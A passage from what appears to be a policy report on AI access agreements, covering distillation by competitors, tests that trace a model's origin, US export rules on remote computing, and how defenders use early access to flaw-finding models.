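But distillers need continued access. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time. If so, a distiller that loses its account is hurt again with each new generation of models, much as an influenza vaccine maker would be if it lost access to new virus samples.

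The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A worse answer could cause the Zambian hospital to miss a security flaw. An access agreement should forbid secretly altering answers to approved users, because the suspension clause promises them reasons and an appeal, and they would get neither.

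### Tracing a model's origin

Copied weights are easier to trace than copied answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a language model retains more of the later examples in its training than the earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle these examples at random. If a suspect model also tends to assign higher probabilities to examples that come later in that random order, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

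The test covered more than 40 altered versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would match the training order as closely as the suspect model did (the p-value) was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test works only if the developer kept a record of the training order.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test of whether two models are related that needs only the models' outputs. It identified 146 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Because a match doesn't show which model came first, they also designed a test that compares the weights of two related models with those of a third from the same family. This second test picked the original in 95% of cases, but an auditor needs the weights, which a company that sells only hosted access is unlikely to hand over voluntarily.

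A distilled student model has no copied weights, so the auditor has to look for traces of the teacher model in the student's output. In *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, a secret key watermarks the teacher's text by slightly influencing its choice of words, and a student trained on that text inherits a faint trace. The auditor compares the student's answers with text the teacher produced under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the best match of all 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. Such tests may soon have practical uses, because Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

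Other tests work without a watermark. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the grammar of the suspect model's answers with the grammar of answers from several possible teachers, and name a teacher only if the match stands out. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether the suspect predicts a teacher's text better than an earlier version of the suspect did. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 without it, then check which group the suspect resembles.

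| Test | What it detects | Cases it caught | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Copied weights | All but six of more than 40, at a p-value of about 1 in 100 million or lower | The auditor sets the rate in advance |
| Existing test run by Li and colleagues | Copied weights | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |
| Chang and colleagues | Distillation from watermarked text | 79% of 1,200 models with the easiest watermark setting, 45% with the hardest | 0.1% |
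| Jang and colleagues | Distillation | 18 of 19 maths models, 15 of 19 conversation models | 0 of 19 in each group |
| Rawat and colleagues | Distillation | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 with familiar teachers, 5 of 19 with new ones |
| Chen and Du | Distillation | All | None, but the test could not guarantee a rate below 2% |

Most of the students in the distillation trials were small models that the researchers had trained themselves, each from one known teacher. Some evidence also comes from models in public use. Jang and colleagues correctly traced 12 released models to DeepSeek-R1, even though other groups had trained them further after the distillation.

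### What an arbitrator could conclude

A developer might accuse a company of distillation and submit a test with a p-value of 0.001. This means that an innocent model would match this well once in 1,000 times, not that the company is 99.9% likely to be guilty. The strength of that evidence depends on why the developer suspected this company.

If an auditor screened 1,000 models, ten of them distilled, the Meta test at its strictest setting would catch four or five of the ten and wrongly flag about one other. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch eight but wrongly flag about 50. The test is therefore better for checking a company that account logs already point to than for finding suspects.

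The error rates are uncertain. Even if the trials were independent, zero false accusations in 19 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Disputes would also tend to involve new frontier models, and Rawat and colleagues made their five false accusations on new teachers. Their test failed completely when they had only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. Many companies hide that reasoning from customers, although a developer could show it to an auditor in confidence.

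Even a perfect test would prove only that the company's model had learned from the developer's text. It wouldn't show who collected the text or whether that person had accepted the contract. People post collections of model answers online, and the company might have downloaded one. The developer would still need account or payment records to connect the company to a breach, and other evidence to show how much the company had gained.

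Jang and colleagues warn that a negative result doesn't prove that nobody used the teacher model, and that a positive result isn't conclusive either. *Stemma* (2026), which describes another test of whether models are related, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade detection. An arbitrator can't assume that about a company with a lot of money at stake.

A model may also have more than one source. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a test for related models that lists likely sources instead of naming just one. In a trial with two true sources among 50 candidates, the lists averaged 2.1 models, with 96% coverage of the true sources.

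The agreement could make such evidence more useful by naming in advance the test, the highest acceptable error rate and a neutral auditor. A positive result wouldn't decide the case, but the company would then have to show the auditor its training records. These terms would bind only companies that had signed.

### Where to check users

National authorities run the Nagoya Protocol's checkpoints, and most have gathered little information. An AI agreement could rely on organisations that already deal with users for business reasons:

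| Checkpoint | What it can check | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Identity, requests and volume of use | Before and during use | Sees only its own customers |
| Cloud provider | Identity, ownership and amount of computing | Before and during use | Often can't tell which model a customer runs |
| Public buyer | Licences and declared origin of a product | Before purchase | Reaches only suppliers to governments |
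| Regulator of sales | Whether the seller has signed the agreement | Before or during sale | Misses private use |

The model host is best placed to prevent misuse because it can refuse a request before any harm occurs. Cloud providers matter more once the weights have left the developer, since running a large model takes many expensive chips. A provider could ask customers who rent that much computing power to identify themselves and state their purpose.

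Checks on purchases and sales are better suited to collecting payments than to preventing misuse. A health ministry could require the supplier of a diagnostic tool to declare which models it had used and show that it had paid what it owed. This requirement would reach companies that had never signed a contract with the developer, as James Love's point-of-sale proposal would for vaccine makers. It wouldn't stop a criminal from using a leaked model, because the criminal doesn't need to sell anything to a ministry.

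### The American rule on remote computing

A government can at least order computing suppliers to check their customers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, brought a rule requiring this into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round American limits on chip exports.

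The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

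*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the requirement that data centres and exporters perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. An AI agreement would need similar checks from cloud providers. But the rule covers where a customer is based and who owns it, so complying with it wouldn't reveal that a customer was running a leaked model.

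The same rule abolished an export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. China's draft controls, by contrast, would require licences for some exports of weights.

It is too early to know whether the customer checks work, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, so officials may struggle to prove a violation when a customer's ownership runs through several countries. Morrison Foerster also calls the department's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access deals "contestable", so companies may dispute them.

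Officials have had trouble tracking even the chips. Johnson cites reports that some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, may have gone to China. Model weights, which are files, would be much harder to track than chips.

Stricter checks also burden buyers who follow the rules. The department now requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except by qualifying American companies, because it sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. A legitimate Indonesian data centre may therefore face delays.

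### When a substitute is months away

Suspension is a serious threat only if the user has no good alternative. Within about two weeks of the American cut-off of June 2026, two Asian companies launched products they presented as substitutes for Anthropic's suspended models. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sakana AI of Tokyo combined several existing models to match Fable 5 on benchmarks, without training a frontier model itself. 360 Security of Beijing said that its tool for finding software flaws rivalled Mythos. Both companies had presumably started work before the cut-off, but it gave them a good opportunity to find customers.

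A signatory still gets the newest abilities some months early with each generation of models. It also gets reserved capacity, technical support and a way to appeal. Free hosted access may cost the Zambian hospital less than a free download, because the hospital would have to buy or rent chips to run the downloaded model.

A large company with its own data centre gains much less from signing, and under the model agreement it would owe a share of its sales. The agreement could therefore attract the users who need subsidies but not the companies that would pay for them. Governments could avoid this by charging all large companies, whether or not they had signed.

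The lag of open-weight models also limits how long a restriction improves safety. If open models are six months behind, a two-year vetting requirement provides little protection in its last 18 months but still burdens honest users. The agreement should therefore require a review of each restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears. The developer could keep the restriction if its own model was still clearly better at the dangerous task.

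### What defenders can do with a delay

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. A software maker that gets a powerful flaw-finding model before attackers do can repair its product and send out the update. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers some evidence from 2026. Its partners got Mythos Preview about 11 weeks before 360 Security announced its rival tool. Each flaw repaired in that time is closed to attackers, whichever model they use.

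The partners found flaws faster than software makers could repair them. Repairing the first 10,000 would take 100 days at 100 repairs a day, or 500 days at 20 a day. Several more generations of open models would probably appear within those 500 days. Hospitals and other users then have to install the updates, and many do so late. The developer or a common fund could make a delay more useful by paying for repairs and helping such institutions install them.

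Biological defences usually take longer to build. A few months might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders, but probably not to develop a vaccine and deliver it to most of the world. A restriction on a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would therefore need to last much longer. That would depend on open-weight developers keeping the same ability out of the models they publish.
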